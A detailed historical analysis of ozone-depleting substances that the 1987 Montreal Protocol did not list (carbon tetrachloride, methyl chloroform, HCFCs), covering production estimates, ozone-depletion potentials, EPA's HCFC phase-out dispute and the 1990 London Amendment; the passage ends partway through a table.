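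Governments had restricted many of these uses before anyone regulated carbon tetrachloride to protect the ozone layer. The chemical damages the liver and kidneys, and the recommended limit for workers was 10 parts per million in air over an eight-hour day. The United States had banned it as a solvent. UNEP reported that by 1989 the United States, Europe and Japan limited uses other than feedstock to between 3 and 9 per cent of production.

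Even this small share could be a large tonnage, because total carbon tetrachloride production was very large. If the world consumed about 1.2 million tonnes of listed CFCs a year, roughly 1 million tonnes of that was CFC-11 and CFC-12, and making it took around 1.2 million tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. If 3 to 9 per cent of all carbon tetrachloride production went to direct uses worldwide, those uses took roughly 37,000 to 119,000 tonnes a year, or about 41,000 to 131,000 ODP tonnes. Methyl chloroform output in the three main industrial regions was about 72,000 ODP tonnes in 1989, so the treaty's two omissions could have been of similar size in ODP tonnes.

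This estimate is rough. It applies the rich countries' share to the whole world, which probably makes it too low, since other countries restricted the solvent less. It also treats all direct use as emissions, which makes it too high, since chemical plants recovered or destroyed some of what they used. The result fits the scientific group's finding in February 1987 that carbon tetrachloride probably accounted for more than 2 per cent of ozone depletion.

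Even ministers could easily confuse total production with direct use. In the parliamentary answer of May 1989 recorded in Hansard, Virginia Bottomley said that less carbon tetrachloride was produced than methyl chloroform. CFC plants alone must have consumed more than a million tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, so her statement can only be right if it left out feedstock.

Measurements of the air gave an independent check. UNEP's panels reported in 1989 that the concentration of carbon tetrachloride had recently been rising by about 1 per cent a year, and that the chemical was contributing about as much to ozone loss as CFC-11. Part of that loss must have come from earlier decades of use, because carbon tetrachloride lasts a long time in the atmosphere. It is 92 per cent chlorine by mass, so by the rough ODP formula, an ODP of 1.0 to 1.2 implies a lifetime of about 42 to 50 years, close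 to that of CFC-11.

With that lifetime, natural processes remove a little over 2 per cent of the gas each year. For the concentration to rise by 1 per cent a year, emissions have to replace this loss and add another 1 per cent. Emissions would therefore have had to fall by roughly 30 per cent just to stop the rise.

UNEP considered the rise in atmospheric carbon tetrachloride a reason to doubt its own assumption that emissions would not grow. But the gas is so long-lived that constant emissions could also have produced the rise, so it does not show that users were buying more. The measurements prove that a great deal of carbon tetrachloride was escaping, but they do not establish whether anyone had switched to it from CFCs.

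### Figures for China, India and the former Soviet Union

Direct use was probably more common outside the countries that had restricted it. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 that industry still used the solvent widely in parts of Europe, the Soviet Union and much of the Third World, but gave no tonnages. The figures that UNEP assembled by country are for 1995, in tonnes:

| Country | Feedstock use | Other information |
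|---|---|---|
| China | 52,400 | 459 tonnes in non-feedstock uses |
| India | 25,000 (estimate, for CFCs only) | No figure for direct use |
| Russia | 28,596 (unofficial) | 2,486 tonnes exported |
| Ukraine | Not given | About 9,000 tonnes produced |

China's direct use was less than 1 per cent of its total, and the Russian figures leave nothing for domestic direct use. UNEP put the carbon tetrachloride needed worldwide for CFCs at between 240,000 and 285,000 tonnes. If that was 95 per cent of production, all other uses came to about 13,000 to 15,000 tonnes. Process agents accounted for some 10,000 tonnes of this, which leaves perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes for cleaning, fumigation, laboratories and other uses.

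These figures are weak evidence of how much carbon tetrachloride was used in the late 1980s. By 1995 the treaty covered the chemical, and developed countries, including the former Soviet states, faced an 85 per cent cut that January, according to UNEP's *Annex B*. The press account of widespread solvent use in 1989 and the low figures for 1995 could both be accurate if use fell sharply in between.

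The low figures may also be incomplete. UNEP's panel found production data hard to obtain and interpret, because the same chemical is both feedstock and final product. A decade later, UNEP circulated a study that discussed 18 process-agent uses of controlled substances, 11 of which had apparently never been submitted to its technical panel. SPARC, an international research project on the stratosphere, has noted that the emissions scientists infer from air measurements have continued to exceed what governments report.

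### Whether carbon tetrachloride replaced CFC-113

There is no direct evidence that firms replaced CFC-113 with carbon tetrachloride after 1987. The 3 to 9 per cent range for 1989 covers only one year, and the national figures for 1995 come too late. A test like the one for methyl chloroform would need yearly sales to direct users from about 1985 to 1990, excluding feedstock. Total production cannot be used instead, because changes in demand from CFC plants would hide a shift of a few thousand tonnes.

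In the United States, total production closely followed the CFC business. It exceeded a billion pounds (about 454,000 tonnes) a year in the early 1970s and then fell by roughly 8 per cent a year between 1974 and 1994, according to EPA (2017). EPA attributed the decline to the Montreal Protocol and the American law of 1990, but the decline began thirteen years before the Protocol. Falling demand for CFC propellants is a likelier cause of the early decline, since EPA also notes that growth had slowed in the early 1970s as other aerosol propellants reached the market.

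The limited indirect evidence suggests that existing uses of carbon tetrachloride continued. Fumigation, oil extraction and process-agent uses did not depend on CFC-113. Carbon tetrachloride could do some of the same cleaning as CFC-113, and UNIDO lists it alongside CFCs and methyl chloroform as a degreasing and dry-cleaning solvent, but this shows only that a switch was possible. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) reported that solvent users were replacing CFCs with water-based cleaning, alcohol, processes that needed no cleaning, and "other solvents". It did not name carbon tetrachloride, though "other solvents" could include it.

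The same report raised the ODP of CFC-113 from the treaty's 0.8 to 1.07 and put carbon tetrachloride at 1.08. On these values, replacing 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 with the same amount of carbon tetrachloride would have added only about 10 ODP tonnes of damage, instead of 300, but it still would not have helped the ozone layer.

The danger would have grown as CFC limits tightened. Carbon tetrachloride was easy to make and widely available, and halving production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would have left carbon tetrachloride producers with around 600,000 tonnes a year that they could no longer sell as feedstock. Some could have adjusted their plants to make perchloroethylene, another chlorinated solvent. Others would have had a reason to sell the surplus at low prices to new buyers, most likely in countries with weak rules on workplace exposure. If direct users had taken even a tenth of the surplus,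 they would have added about 66,000 ODP tonnes a year that the treaty did not count.

This was never tested, because the parties agreed to phase out carbon tetrachloride in June 1990, when only the freeze on CFCs was in force. The 1987 schedule did not require any cut in CFCs until July 1993. The absence of a recorded shift is therefore weak evidence of what solvent users would have done if CFCs had become scarce while carbon tetrachloride remained uncontrolled.

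## HCFCs, the substitutes the treaty accepted

The negotiators of 1987 left HCFCs uncontrolled because they wanted industry to have something to switch to. A foam maker who replaced CFC-11 with an HCFC was doing what they hoped for, even though the HCFC still destroyed some ozone. In a 1990 resolution, the parties called HCFCs "transitional substances", meaning temporary replacements for CFCs. American companies and environmental groups both accepted a transition, but their proposed end dates were ten to fifteen years apart.

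### How hydrogen keeps chlorine out of the stratosphere

HCFC-22 and CFC-12 differ by one atom. CFC-12 has two chlorine and two fluorine atoms bonded to its carbon (CCl₂F₂). HCFC-22 has a hydrogen atom in place of one of the chlorines (CHClF₂), and a hydroxyl radical can pull that hydrogen away to form water:

CHClF₂ + OH → CClF₂ + H₂O

The rest of the molecule soon reacts with oxygen and falls apart, and rain washes out most of the chlorine.

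HCFC-22 takes years to react with hydroxyl, so some of it still reaches the stratosphere. In *Ozone Depletion and Chlorine Loading Potentials*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's 1991 ozone assessment, Pyle, Solomon and colleagues gave HCFC-22 an average lifetime of 15.8 years and estimated that it would last about 240 years if only the stratosphere removed it. The ratio of these lifetimes implies that about 7 per cent of emissions break down in the stratosphere.

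The 15.8-year figure depends on the lifetime of methyl chloroform, which scientists estimated by comparing emissions with the amount still in the air. *Future Chlorine-Bromine Loading and Ozone Depletion*, by Prather, Ibrahim and colleagues in the same assessment, used a lifetime of 7 years for methyl chloroform's removal by hydroxyl. Laboratory measurements showed that hydroxyl reacts with HCFC-22 about 2.4 times more slowly, which gives a lifetime of about 17 years, and the small loss in the stratosphere shortens this to 15.8. An error in the methyl chloroform figure would therefore carry over to the lifetime of every HCFC. Pyle and colleagues gave HCFC-22 an ODP of 0.055 but, partly for this reason, were 90 per cent confident only that it was below 0.11.

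HCFC-22 also breaks up slowly once it reaches the stratosphere, and much of it sinks back down intact. The rough ODP formula assumes that a compound releases its chlorine about as readily as CFC-11. HCFC-22 releases it less readily, so its ODP is about a third of what the formula predicts. The table gives Pyle and colleagues' best estimates, with the share destroyed in the stratosphere calculated from their lifetime estimates.

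| Substance | Lifetime (years) | Share destroyed in the stratosphere | Chlorine reaching the stratosphere per kilogram emitted (CFC-11 = 1) | ODP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 | 15.8 | 7% | 0.15 | 0.055 |
| HCFC-123 | 1.7 | 4% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| HCFC-141b | 10.8 | 14% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| HCFC-142b | 22.4 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.065 |

HCFC-22 and HCFC-141b deliver the same amount of chlorine to the stratosphere per kilogram, but HCFC-141b has twice the ODP because it breaks up about three times faster there. Its true effect could be slightly higher, because the estimates leave out some chlorine compounds that probably form when hydroxyl attacks HCFC-141b or HCFC-142b and that might last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

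### The CFC uses that HCFCs took over

HCFCs went into refrigeration, insulating foam and solvents, all previously major uses of CFCs, according to the 2018 explainer *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* The explainer rates HCFCs as 88 to 98 per cent less effective than CFC-11 at depleting ozone.

The main HCFCs in cooling equipment were HCFC-22 and HCFC-123. Companies had made HCFC-22 since the 1940s, largely for air conditioning and refrigeration. HCFC-123 was a newer replacement for CFC-11 in chillers, the large machines that cool office buildings and hospitals. In a rule published in December 1993, EPA estimated that more than 67,000 chillers in the United States still ran on CFCs, and that such machines lasted 30 years or longer. Many owners had to modify their chillers before switching refrigerants, and the replacement needed a compatible lubricating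 oil and had to preserve the machine's efficiency and capacity.

Manufacturers use a gas to form the bubbles in foam, and in insulating foam the trapped gas also slows the flow of heat. HCFC-141b replaced CFC-11 in rigid polyurethane, and HCFC-142b replaced CFC-12 in polystyrene board. EPA expected that by 1994 and 1995 other products would take more than 23 per cent of the American market for polyurethane insulation board and HCFC foam would take the rest.

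Some firms also used HCFC-141b as a solvent, but the case for this use was weaker. Its ODP of 0.11 is slightly higher than the 0.1 that the Protocol assigns to methyl chloroform. Replacing CFC-113 with HCFC-141b would therefore avoid most of the ozone damage, but replacing methyl chloroform with it would not reduce it. American law nevertheless scheduled methyl chloroform to be phased out before HCFC-141b. ODP alone cannot justify that difference. A better justification is that methyl chloroform users already had other options, while some foam makers had no ready replacement for CFCs except an HCFC.

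### How the time horizon changes the ODP

The standard ODP counts all the ozone that a substance will ever destroy. Counting only the first ten or twenty years leaves out most of CFC-11's damage but much less of HCFC-22's, because HCFC-22 acts sooner. HCFC-22's ODP relative to CFC-11 is therefore higher over these shorter periods.

Pyle and colleagues gave a formula for this. With CFC-11's lifetime set at 55 years, as in the 1991 assessment, it becomes:

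ODP over *t* years = *k* × [*τ* × (1 − e^(−*t* ÷ *τ*))] ÷ [55 × (1 − e^(−*t* ÷ 55))]

Here *τ* is the HCFC's lifetime in years. The factor *k* combines how much chlorine a kilogram of the HCFC contains with how readily the stratosphere frees that chlorine, both relative to CFC-11. For HCFC-22, *k* is about 0.19. Over ten years, the top bracket is 7.4 and the bottom one is 9.1, which gives an ODP of about 0.16. Over a very long period, the brackets approach 15.8 and 55, and the ODP falls to 0.055.

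Solomon and Albritton published a fuller set of values in *Nature* in 1992, and EPA reprinted some of them in its 1993 rule:

| Substance | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HCFC-123 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| HCFC-141b | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| HCFC-142b | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

On these figures, replacing a kilogram of CFC-11 with a kilogram of HCFC-141b avoids 89 per cent of the damage over 500 years, but only 67 per cent over 20 years and 55 per cent over 10. HCFC-141b is better than CFC-11 at every horizon, but over shorter horizons it compares less well with a chlorine-free replacement, especially one that would be ready only a few years later.

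The time horizon can also change which HCFC looks best. HCFC-123 scores slightly worse than HCFC-22 over 10 years but much better over 20 years or more, because it does nearly all of its damage in the first few years.

Which horizon to use depends on the purpose. In 1991 scientists expected chlorine in the atmosphere to peak in the late 1990s, so anyone worried about ozone loss over the next decade had good reason to use the 10-year figures. The long-term figures matter more for the ozone layer's recovery, because CFCs will still be in the air long after the HCFCs have gone.

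### How much industry produced

The main production series comes from the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), an industry programme that collected data from manufacturers. The table gives production in tonnes from AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*. It includes HFC-134a, a hydrofluorocarbon, which contains no chlorine and does not deplete ozone.

| Substance | 1987 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
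|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five listed CFCs | 1,062,458 | 658,325 | 145,612 | 36,124 |
| HCFC-22 | 173,304 | 213,714 | 243,468 | 243,847 |
| HCFC-141b | – | 99 | 113,154 | 134,393 |
| HCFC-142b | 6,883 | 18,757 | 38,711 | 43,109 |
| HFC-134a | – | 189 | 73,769 | 132,013 |

By weight, the output of the three HCFCs in 2000 was about 40 per cent of CFC output in 1987. The comparison looks very different in ODP tonnes. Hoffmann, in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, a chapter of a Danish report on life-cycle assessment, lists the ODPs that UNEP used in 2002. They give the following totals for 2000:

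- HCFC-22: 243,847 × 0.055 = 13,400 ODP tonnes
- HCFC-141b: 134,393 × 0.11 = 14,800 ODP tonnes
- HCFC-142b: 43,109 × 0.065 = 2,800 ODP tonnes

The total is about 31,000 ODP tonnes, or 3 per cent of the 1.01 million ODP tonnes of CFCs that the same companies made in 1987. HCFC-141b contributed the most, although the companies made far more HCFC-22.

Using 10-year ODPs raises the HCFC total to the equivalent of about 109,000 tonnes of CFC-11. That is 11 per cent of the 1987 CFC figure, and the true share would be somewhat higher, because the longest-lived CFCs also have lower ODPs over ten years than over the long term. HCFCs therefore look more than three times as important over ten years as they do over the long term, but they still replaced a much larger source of damage.

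HCFCs were also the smallest of the Protocol's three omissions at the start. The companies made about 10,000 ODP tonnes of them in 1987. The main industrial regions made about 72,000 ODP tonnes of methyl chloroform in 1989, and direct use of carbon tetrachloride came to perhaps 41,000 ODP tonnes or more.

The figures also allow an estimate of how much CFC output HCFCs replaced. Between 1987 and 2000 CFC output fell by about 1,026,000 tonnes, while output of the three HCFCs rose by about 241,000 tonnes, or 23 per cent of the fall. HFC-134a made up another 13 per cent. Water-based cleaning, other gases, recycling and lower leakage must account for most of the rest. The estimate is rough because a tonne of HCFC does not always replace a tonne of CFC, the AFEAS series leaves out HCFC-123, and demand for cooling and insulation was growing anyway.

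Almost all the growth in HCFC-141b came from replacing CFCs, since hardly any company made it before 1990. The 41 per cent growth in HCFC-22 output between 1987 and 2000 is harder to interpret, because output had already been growing by 4.6 per cent a year from 1980 to 1987. If that rate had continued, output would have reached about 312,000 tonnes in 2000, well above the actual figure. Output was above this trend in every year from 1988 to 1994, by a total of about 140,000 tonnes (7,700 ODP tonnes), and below it in every year from 1995 to 2000 except 1996.

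Sales by type of use suggest that some of this early excess came from CFC users. An AFEAS data sheet on HCFC-22, *Production and Atmospheric Release*, groups sales by how quickly the gas escapes. Sales for uses that release it within about two years, mainly open-cell foam, rose from 9,900 tonnes in 1987 to 31,000 in 1990. This increase made up about half of the growth in HCFC-22 over those three years. Foam makers switching from CFCs would produce this pattern, although the data do not identify the buyers.

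HCFC-22 escapes more slowly from other products. The data sheet assumes that refrigeration equipment loses 30 per cent of its gas at the start and most of the rest over several years, and that the products that hold the gas longest lose 2 per cent a year. On these assumptions, about 731,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, roughly three years' production, were still inside equipment and products in 2000. Some of the damage from HCFCs made in the 1990s, especially HCFC-141b in insulating foam, would therefore come well after the expected chlorine peak. The 10-year ODPs assume immediate release, so they overstate how soon that damage would occur.

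### Which producers the figures leave out

AFEAS counted only the companies that reported to it. Earlier industry surveys had the same limitation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* had to treat India, Argentina and several other countries separately from the reporting companies.

By the mid-1990s the main producers missing from the AFEAS figures were probably in China, India and Russia. The CFC-11 and CFC-12 that AFEAS companies made in 1995 required about 145,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. UNEP estimated that CFC production worldwide needed between 240,000 and 285,000 tonnes, which leaves roughly 95,000 to 140,000 tonnes for other producers. UNEP's figures for feedstock use in China, India and Russia add up to about 106,000 tonnes, which is within that range.

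Government reports suggest that the gap in 1994 was much smaller for HCFCs than for CFCs. Hoffmann gives UNEP's totals for that year as 358,100 ODP tonnes of CFCs and 25,100 of HCFCs, while the AFEAS figures are about 225,000 and 24,600. The close match for HCFCs is partly misleading, because countries that had not ratified the 1992 amendment did not necessarily report them. Given the CFC gap, AFEAS overstates how far world CFC production fell. Its HCFC figures for 2000 are best read as a minimum, since production was growing in developing countries.

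### The case for HCFCs as a bridge

The argument for tolerating HCFCs was that they would let industry give up CFCs sooner. A US Senate committee made this case in a December 1989 report that EPA later cited. Expert witnesses had told the committee that delaying the CFC phase-out by three to five years would mean another 20 to 30 years of elevated chlorine. The committee thought a rapid phase-out depended to some extent on having HCFCs available in the near term. It also recognised that standard ODPs did not clearly show how much chlorine each compound would add over the next decade.

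Prather and colleagues modelled both sides of this trade-off. Their baseline assumed that countries followed the phase-out dates agreed in 1990, that HCFC-22 grew by 3 per cent a year until 2020, and that nobody used other HCFCs. They then changed one assumption at a time. The table shows the effect on free chlorine, chlorine in a form that can destroy ozone. Cumulative exposure is the amount by which free chlorine exceeds its 1985 level, added up over the years.

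| Change from the baseline | Peak free chlorine (baseline 3.24 parts per billion) | Cumulative exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and carbon tetrachloride end three years sooner | −0.12 | −28% |
| HCFCs with a 2-year lifetime replace 20% of CFCs | No change | +3% |
| HCFCs with a 20-year lifetime replace 20% of CFCs | No change | +15% |
| HCFC-22 ends on the accelerated CFC schedule | −0.01 | −6% |

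If using HCFCs to meet a fifth of CFC demand brought the end of CFCs forward by three years, the ozone layer would benefit even if the HCFCs were long-lived. The benefit shrinks as HCFC use grows. Assuming the effects are additive and proportional, HCFCs with a 20-year lifetime would cancel the benefit once they replaced about 37 per cent of CFCs. One example scenario in UNEP's 1989 synthesis report had HCFCs replacing half of all CFCs, which would more than cancel the benefit if most of the HCFCs were long-lived. The AFEAS data suggest that the actual share was closer to a quarter.

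Prather and colleagues also assumed, pessimistically, that the modelled 20-year compound would release its chlorine in the stratosphere about three times as readily as HCFC-22 does. The break-even share for HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b would therefore be considerably higher.

The model could not show whether industry needed HCFCs to give up CFCs faster. EPA thought it did, at least in some sectors, and stated in 1993 that HCFCs were the only available alternatives for several important uses. The environmental groups' proposal allowed HCFCs in new equipment until 2000, which suggests that they also accepted some need for HCFCs as a temporary substitute, though they disagreed with industry about how long to allow them.

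### The dispute over end dates

The American law of 1990 required HCFC production to end in 2030 and most uses to stop in 2015. It also let anyone petition EPA for a faster schedule. The Natural Resources Defense Council, Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Defense Fund filed a joint petition in December 1991. The Alliance for a Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group for producers and users of CFCs, also filed a petition, which proposed later dates. Both petitions focused on HCFC-22, HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b, and both proposed ending the use of these chemicals in new equipment before cutting off the supply for existing equipment. The table compares their proposals with the dates that EPA adopted, each taking effect on 1 January.

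| Chemical and use | Environmental groups | Industry alliance | EPA's final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-141b in new products | 2000 | 2010 | 2003 |
| HCFC-141b for servicing | 2005 | 2020 | 2003 |
| HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b in new equipment | 2000 | 2010 | 2010 |
| HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b for servicing | 2005 | 2020 | 2020 |

EPA accepted the industry's dates for HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b. For HCFC-141b, which had the highest ODP, it chose a date much closer to the environmental groups' proposal. HCFC-123 and other compounds with very low ODPs could remain in production until 2030.

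The working life of equipment helps explain why manufacturers wanted late dates. Under the environmental groups' schedule, a company that bought an HCFC-22 chiller in 1999 could buy newly made refrigerant for only about six years, although the machine might last 30. After that, the company would need recycled refrigerant or an expensive conversion. Few buyers would want equipment on those terms, and without buyers, chemical companies would have little reason to build HCFC plants. Trade associations for appliance makers and the air-conditioning industry generally supported the Alliance's dates. EPA made a similar argument for its own approach, which it expected to give more certainty to industries moving quickly out of CFCs.

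Environmental groups could answer that a long guaranteed market would remove the pressure to develop something better. Several commenters on EPA's proposal thought industry could stop using HCFC-141b in foam and HCFC-22 in refrigeration sooner. Others wanted more flexibility in case no replacement appeared. EPA rejected both requests because alternatives were still at an early stage of testing, but it planned to restrict HCFCs to uses with no other environmentally acceptable option. It also required quarterly reports on HCFC production, imports and exports, data of a kind the British trade department had lacked in 1990.

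In a petition dated April 1992, the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), an American research group, asked EPA to calculate ODPs from each compound's peak contribution to chlorine in the atmosphere, relative to CFC-11. IEER argued that the standard method, which EPA described as covering roughly 200 years, hid the effect of HCFCs in the decade when ozone loss would be worst. It also wanted EPA to move HCFC-22, HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b into the class of chemicals with the strictest controls.

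EPA agreed that HCFCs had much higher ODPs over short periods, but it refused on legal grounds to change the method. It said that Congress had based the 0.2 threshold for the strictest class on standard ODPs, and that American ODP values had to be consistent with the Protocol's. EPA contradicted itself about the Protocol, writing first that the parties had not considered any proposal to adopt short-term ODPs and then that they had rejected the idea.

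Its policy argument was stronger. Short-term ODPs give less weight to the damage that long-lived chemicals do after the first few decades, and phasing out those chemicals was essential to restoring the ozone layer. EPA could also consider near-term damage when it set each chemical's phaseout date, without changing the ODPs.

The modelling by Prather and colleagues also suggests that tighter HCFC controls would have done little to lower the coming chlorine peak. Ending HCFC-22 early lowered peak free chlorine by only about 0.3 per cent, because CFCs and other long-lived compounds already in the air dominated the total. Ending it early also reduced cumulative exposure by 6 per cent, mostly through faster recovery after the peak.

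IEER's method would have changed little in the American rules. Only HCFC-141b exceeded the 0.2 threshold over 10 or 20 years. EPA calculated that moving it to the strictest class, with the full extension the law allowed, would have ended its production in 2002, one year earlier than the rule did.

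## How London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 widened the list

By the time EPA set its HCFC dates in December 1993, the parties to the Protocol had widened its controls twice. They agreed limits on methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride in London in June 1990, and on HCFCs in Copenhagen in November 1992. Both decisions resulted from a review that the 1987 negotiators had written into the treaty.

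### From expert panels to proposals

Article 6 required the parties to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They had to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels had a year to report.

According to UNEP, a working group in The Hague set up four panels in October 1988, before the Protocol had entered into force, and the parties approved them at their first meeting in Helsinki in May 1989. Some officials already wanted to go further than the 1987 text. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, called for a complete end to the use of CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

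The panels found a worse problem than the negotiators had assumed in 1987, when the case for limits rested on predicted ozone loss. In 1989 the scientists concluded that chlorine and bromine compounds, largely from human sources, were the main cause of the ozone hole, the severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. The hole had appeared in the late 1970s, when the atmosphere held about 1.5 to 2 parts per billion (ppb) of chlorine. By 1989 the level was about 3 ppb, and the panels expected it to at least double during the next century even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits.

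Mostafa Tolba took these findings to a working group in Nairobi in August 1989. He proposed listing both solvents, with schedules for ending their production, and asked for annual reports on HCFCs. He also wanted limits on every other CFC with an ODP above 0.1. The group's chairman, Victor Buxton of Canada, said this would close a loophole, because companies had developed, or could develop, harmful CFCs the treaty did not name. Several delegations preferred to control all fully halogenated CFCs, whatever their ODP. Some wanted to allow any chemical with an ODP above 0.01 only in critical uses, a rule that would have covered every HCFC in UNEP's table of ODPs.

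One delegation wanted methyl chloroform production to stop in 1992. Several others supported a freeze in 1991 and a commitment to agree on cuts in 1994, while some wanted further studies first. Two associations representing the chlorinated solvent industry attended the session, as did Greenpeace and the Natural Resources Defense Council.

### What the 1989 scenarios compared

UNEP's synthesis report for a session in Geneva in November 1989 compared five possible sets of controls. All five assumed that every country took part and that demand for goods and services using CFCs would grow by 3 per cent a year until 2050. They also assumed that methyl chloroform and HCFC-22 would grow at the same rate unless the treaty limited them, and that carbon tetrachloride emissions would stay constant.

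| Scenario | CFCs | Methyl chloroform | Carbon tetrachloride | Share of CFC market taken by HCFCs | Chlorine in 2050 (ppb) | Further ozone loss at high latitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1987 limits | Grows | Constant | – | 8 | 4–12% |
| 2 | End by 2000 | Grows | Constant | 50%, average ODP 0.05 | 6 | 4–6% |
| 3 | End by 2000 | Frozen at 1986 level | Constant | 50%, average ODP 0.05 | 4.5 | Up to 4% |
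| 4 | End by 2000 | Ends | Ends | 50%, average ODP 0.05 | 3.5 | About 3% |
| 5 | End by 2000 | Ends | Ends | 20%, average ODP 0.02 | Slightly below 3 | Not modelled |

Chlorine from different gases adds up, so the difference between one row and the next shows the effect of each extra control. Ending CFCs instead of halving them lowers chlorine in 2050 by about 2 ppb, even though HCFCs take over half the market. But chlorine still reaches twice its 1989 level, partly because methyl chloroform emissions keep growing. At 3 per cent a year, they would be 6.6 times their 1986 level by 2050. Freezing them lowers chlorine by about 1.5 ppb.

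The fourth scenario eliminates both solvents at once, which lowers chlorine by another 1 ppb but does not show how much each contributes. The fifth changes the assumed market share and average ODP of HCFCs. Together these changes reduce the substitutes' ozone-depleting effect from 2.5 to 0.4 per cent of that of the CFCs replaced across the whole market. UNEP expected chlorine to fall below 2 ppb only in this scenario, sometime after 2100.

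The first and last scenarios differ by about 5 ppb. Ending CFCs accounts for roughly 2 ppb, and controls on substances the 1987 treaty did not cover account for the other 3 ppb. That split depends heavily on the growth assumption. Methyl chloroform output had grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1978, but it was a guess that this growth would continue for another sixty years.

An appendix to the same report, *Transient Scenarios for Atmospheric Chlorine and Bromine*, used a simpler model to study timing. Watson, Kurylo and colleagues (1990), in *Present State of Knowledge of the Upper Atmosphere 1990*, list Prather and Watson as the authors of a study with that title. The model calculates each gas's concentration one year at a time:

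Next year's level = this year's level × *d* + next year's emissions × (1 − *d*) × lifetime ÷ *f*

Here *d* is e^(−1 ÷ lifetime), the share of the gas left after a year, and *f* is the number of tonnes that raises the concentration by one part per trillion. If emissions stay constant, the concentration settles at emissions × lifetime ÷ *f*. For methyl chloroform, the appendix used emissions of 600,000 tonnes a year, a lifetime of 6 years and an *f* of 22,400 tonnes, which gives 161 parts per trillion. Each molecule contains three chlorine atoms, so methyl chloroform contributes about 0.48 parts per billion of chlorine.

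That is about half of the 1 ppb saved in the fourth scenario, so carbon tetrachloride probably accounts for most of the rest. The appendix put carbon tetrachloride emissions at 80,000 tonnes in 1985, close to the middle of the range of 37,000 to 119,000 tonnes estimated above for direct use.

The model gave these results for CFCs, the two solvents and HCFC-22 together:

| Change in emissions | Peak chlorine (ppb) | Year when chlorine falls below 2 ppb |
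|---|---|---|
| All end in 1995 | 4.24 | 2055 |
| All end in 2000 | 4.78 | 2073 |
| All end in 2005 | 5.28 | 2091 |
| All fall by 90% in 2000 | 4.78 | After 2175 |
| All fall by 80% in 2000 | 4.78 | Never |
| Methyl chloroform continues until 2030, the rest end in 2000 | 4.78 | About 2073 |

A permanent exception for a tenth of emissions would delay recovery by more than a century, mainly because of the long-lived CFCs and carbon tetrachloride. Another thirty years of methyl chloroform would hardly change the recovery date, although it would keep chlorine almost 0.5 ppb higher for much of that time.

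The same reasoning applied to HCFCs. Prather and Watson calculated the effect of replacing all 1.82 million tonnes of annual emissions with a hypothetical compound that, like HCFC-22, had an atmospheric lifetime of about 15 years. If its use stopped in 2030, chlorine would fall below 2 ppb at most four years later than without any substitute. But if the compound replaced only half of the emissions and its use never stopped, chlorine would still be at 2.35 ppb in 2100. These results supported allowing HCFCs temporarily, provided that the parties set an end date.

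The recovery dates are uncertain. Making every gas's lifetime 25 per cent shorter or longer moved the date by about twenty years in either direction. The comparisons between scenarios are more reliable, because an error in the lifetimes would shift every scenario's date in the same direction.

### Why adding a substance took longer than tightening a limit

The parties could strengthen the treaty by adjustment or amendment. An adjustment changed the limits on substances already listed. It took effect for every party to that list, without ratification, six months after the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, sent out notice of it. An amendment added substances or duties and bound only the states that ratified it.

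The difference exists because a state that joined the 1987 treaty accepted that the others might later tighten the limits on eight chemicals, but did not accept limits on an industry the treaty did not mention. It could decide separately whether to accept those.

Adjustments were still hard to pass. If the parties could not reach consensus, the 1987 text required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of controlled substances, which gave the largest consumers strong influence. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among the Article 5 parties and among the rest. In Nairobi, several developing countries had asked for a stricter rule, under which no decision affecting them could pass without the consent of every developing-country party present and voting.

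The London meeting allows a direct comparison of the two procedures because the parties adopted both a set of adjustments and an amendment there. The adjustments, which covered the original CFCs and halons, entered into force about eight months later, on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The amendment, which covered the solvents, needed at least twenty ratifications and could not take effect before 1 January 1992. It entered into force on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). The European Community did not approve it until December 1991 (Council of the European Communities, *Council Decision of 12 December 1991*, 1991).

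The amendment also gave states a reason to ratify. Within a year of its entry into force, its parties had to ban trade in each newly listed substance with any state that had not accepted the limits on it, even one that had joined the 1987 treaty. A state that had joined only the 1987 treaty could keep buying CFCs from parties, but not methyl chloroform. The Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), a British government paper, states that the ban would apply to countries that had neither ratified the amendment nor submitted the required data by 12 May 1993.

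### What the parties agreed in London

The London Amendment added Annex B, a new list with three groups. The first contained ten more CFCs, most of them little used. Listing them closed Tolba's loophole before industry had much reason to exploit it. Carbon tetrachloride, with an ODP of 1.1, and methyl chloroform, with an ODP of 0.1, each had its own group, so a country could not offset one against the other.

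The amendment also removed feedstock from the definition of production, which solved the double-counting problem for carbon tetrachloride.

The table shows the limits for developed countries after each meeting. Each limit starts on 1 January unless the treaty set a different date. The cuts for the solvents are relative to 1989.

| Substance | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
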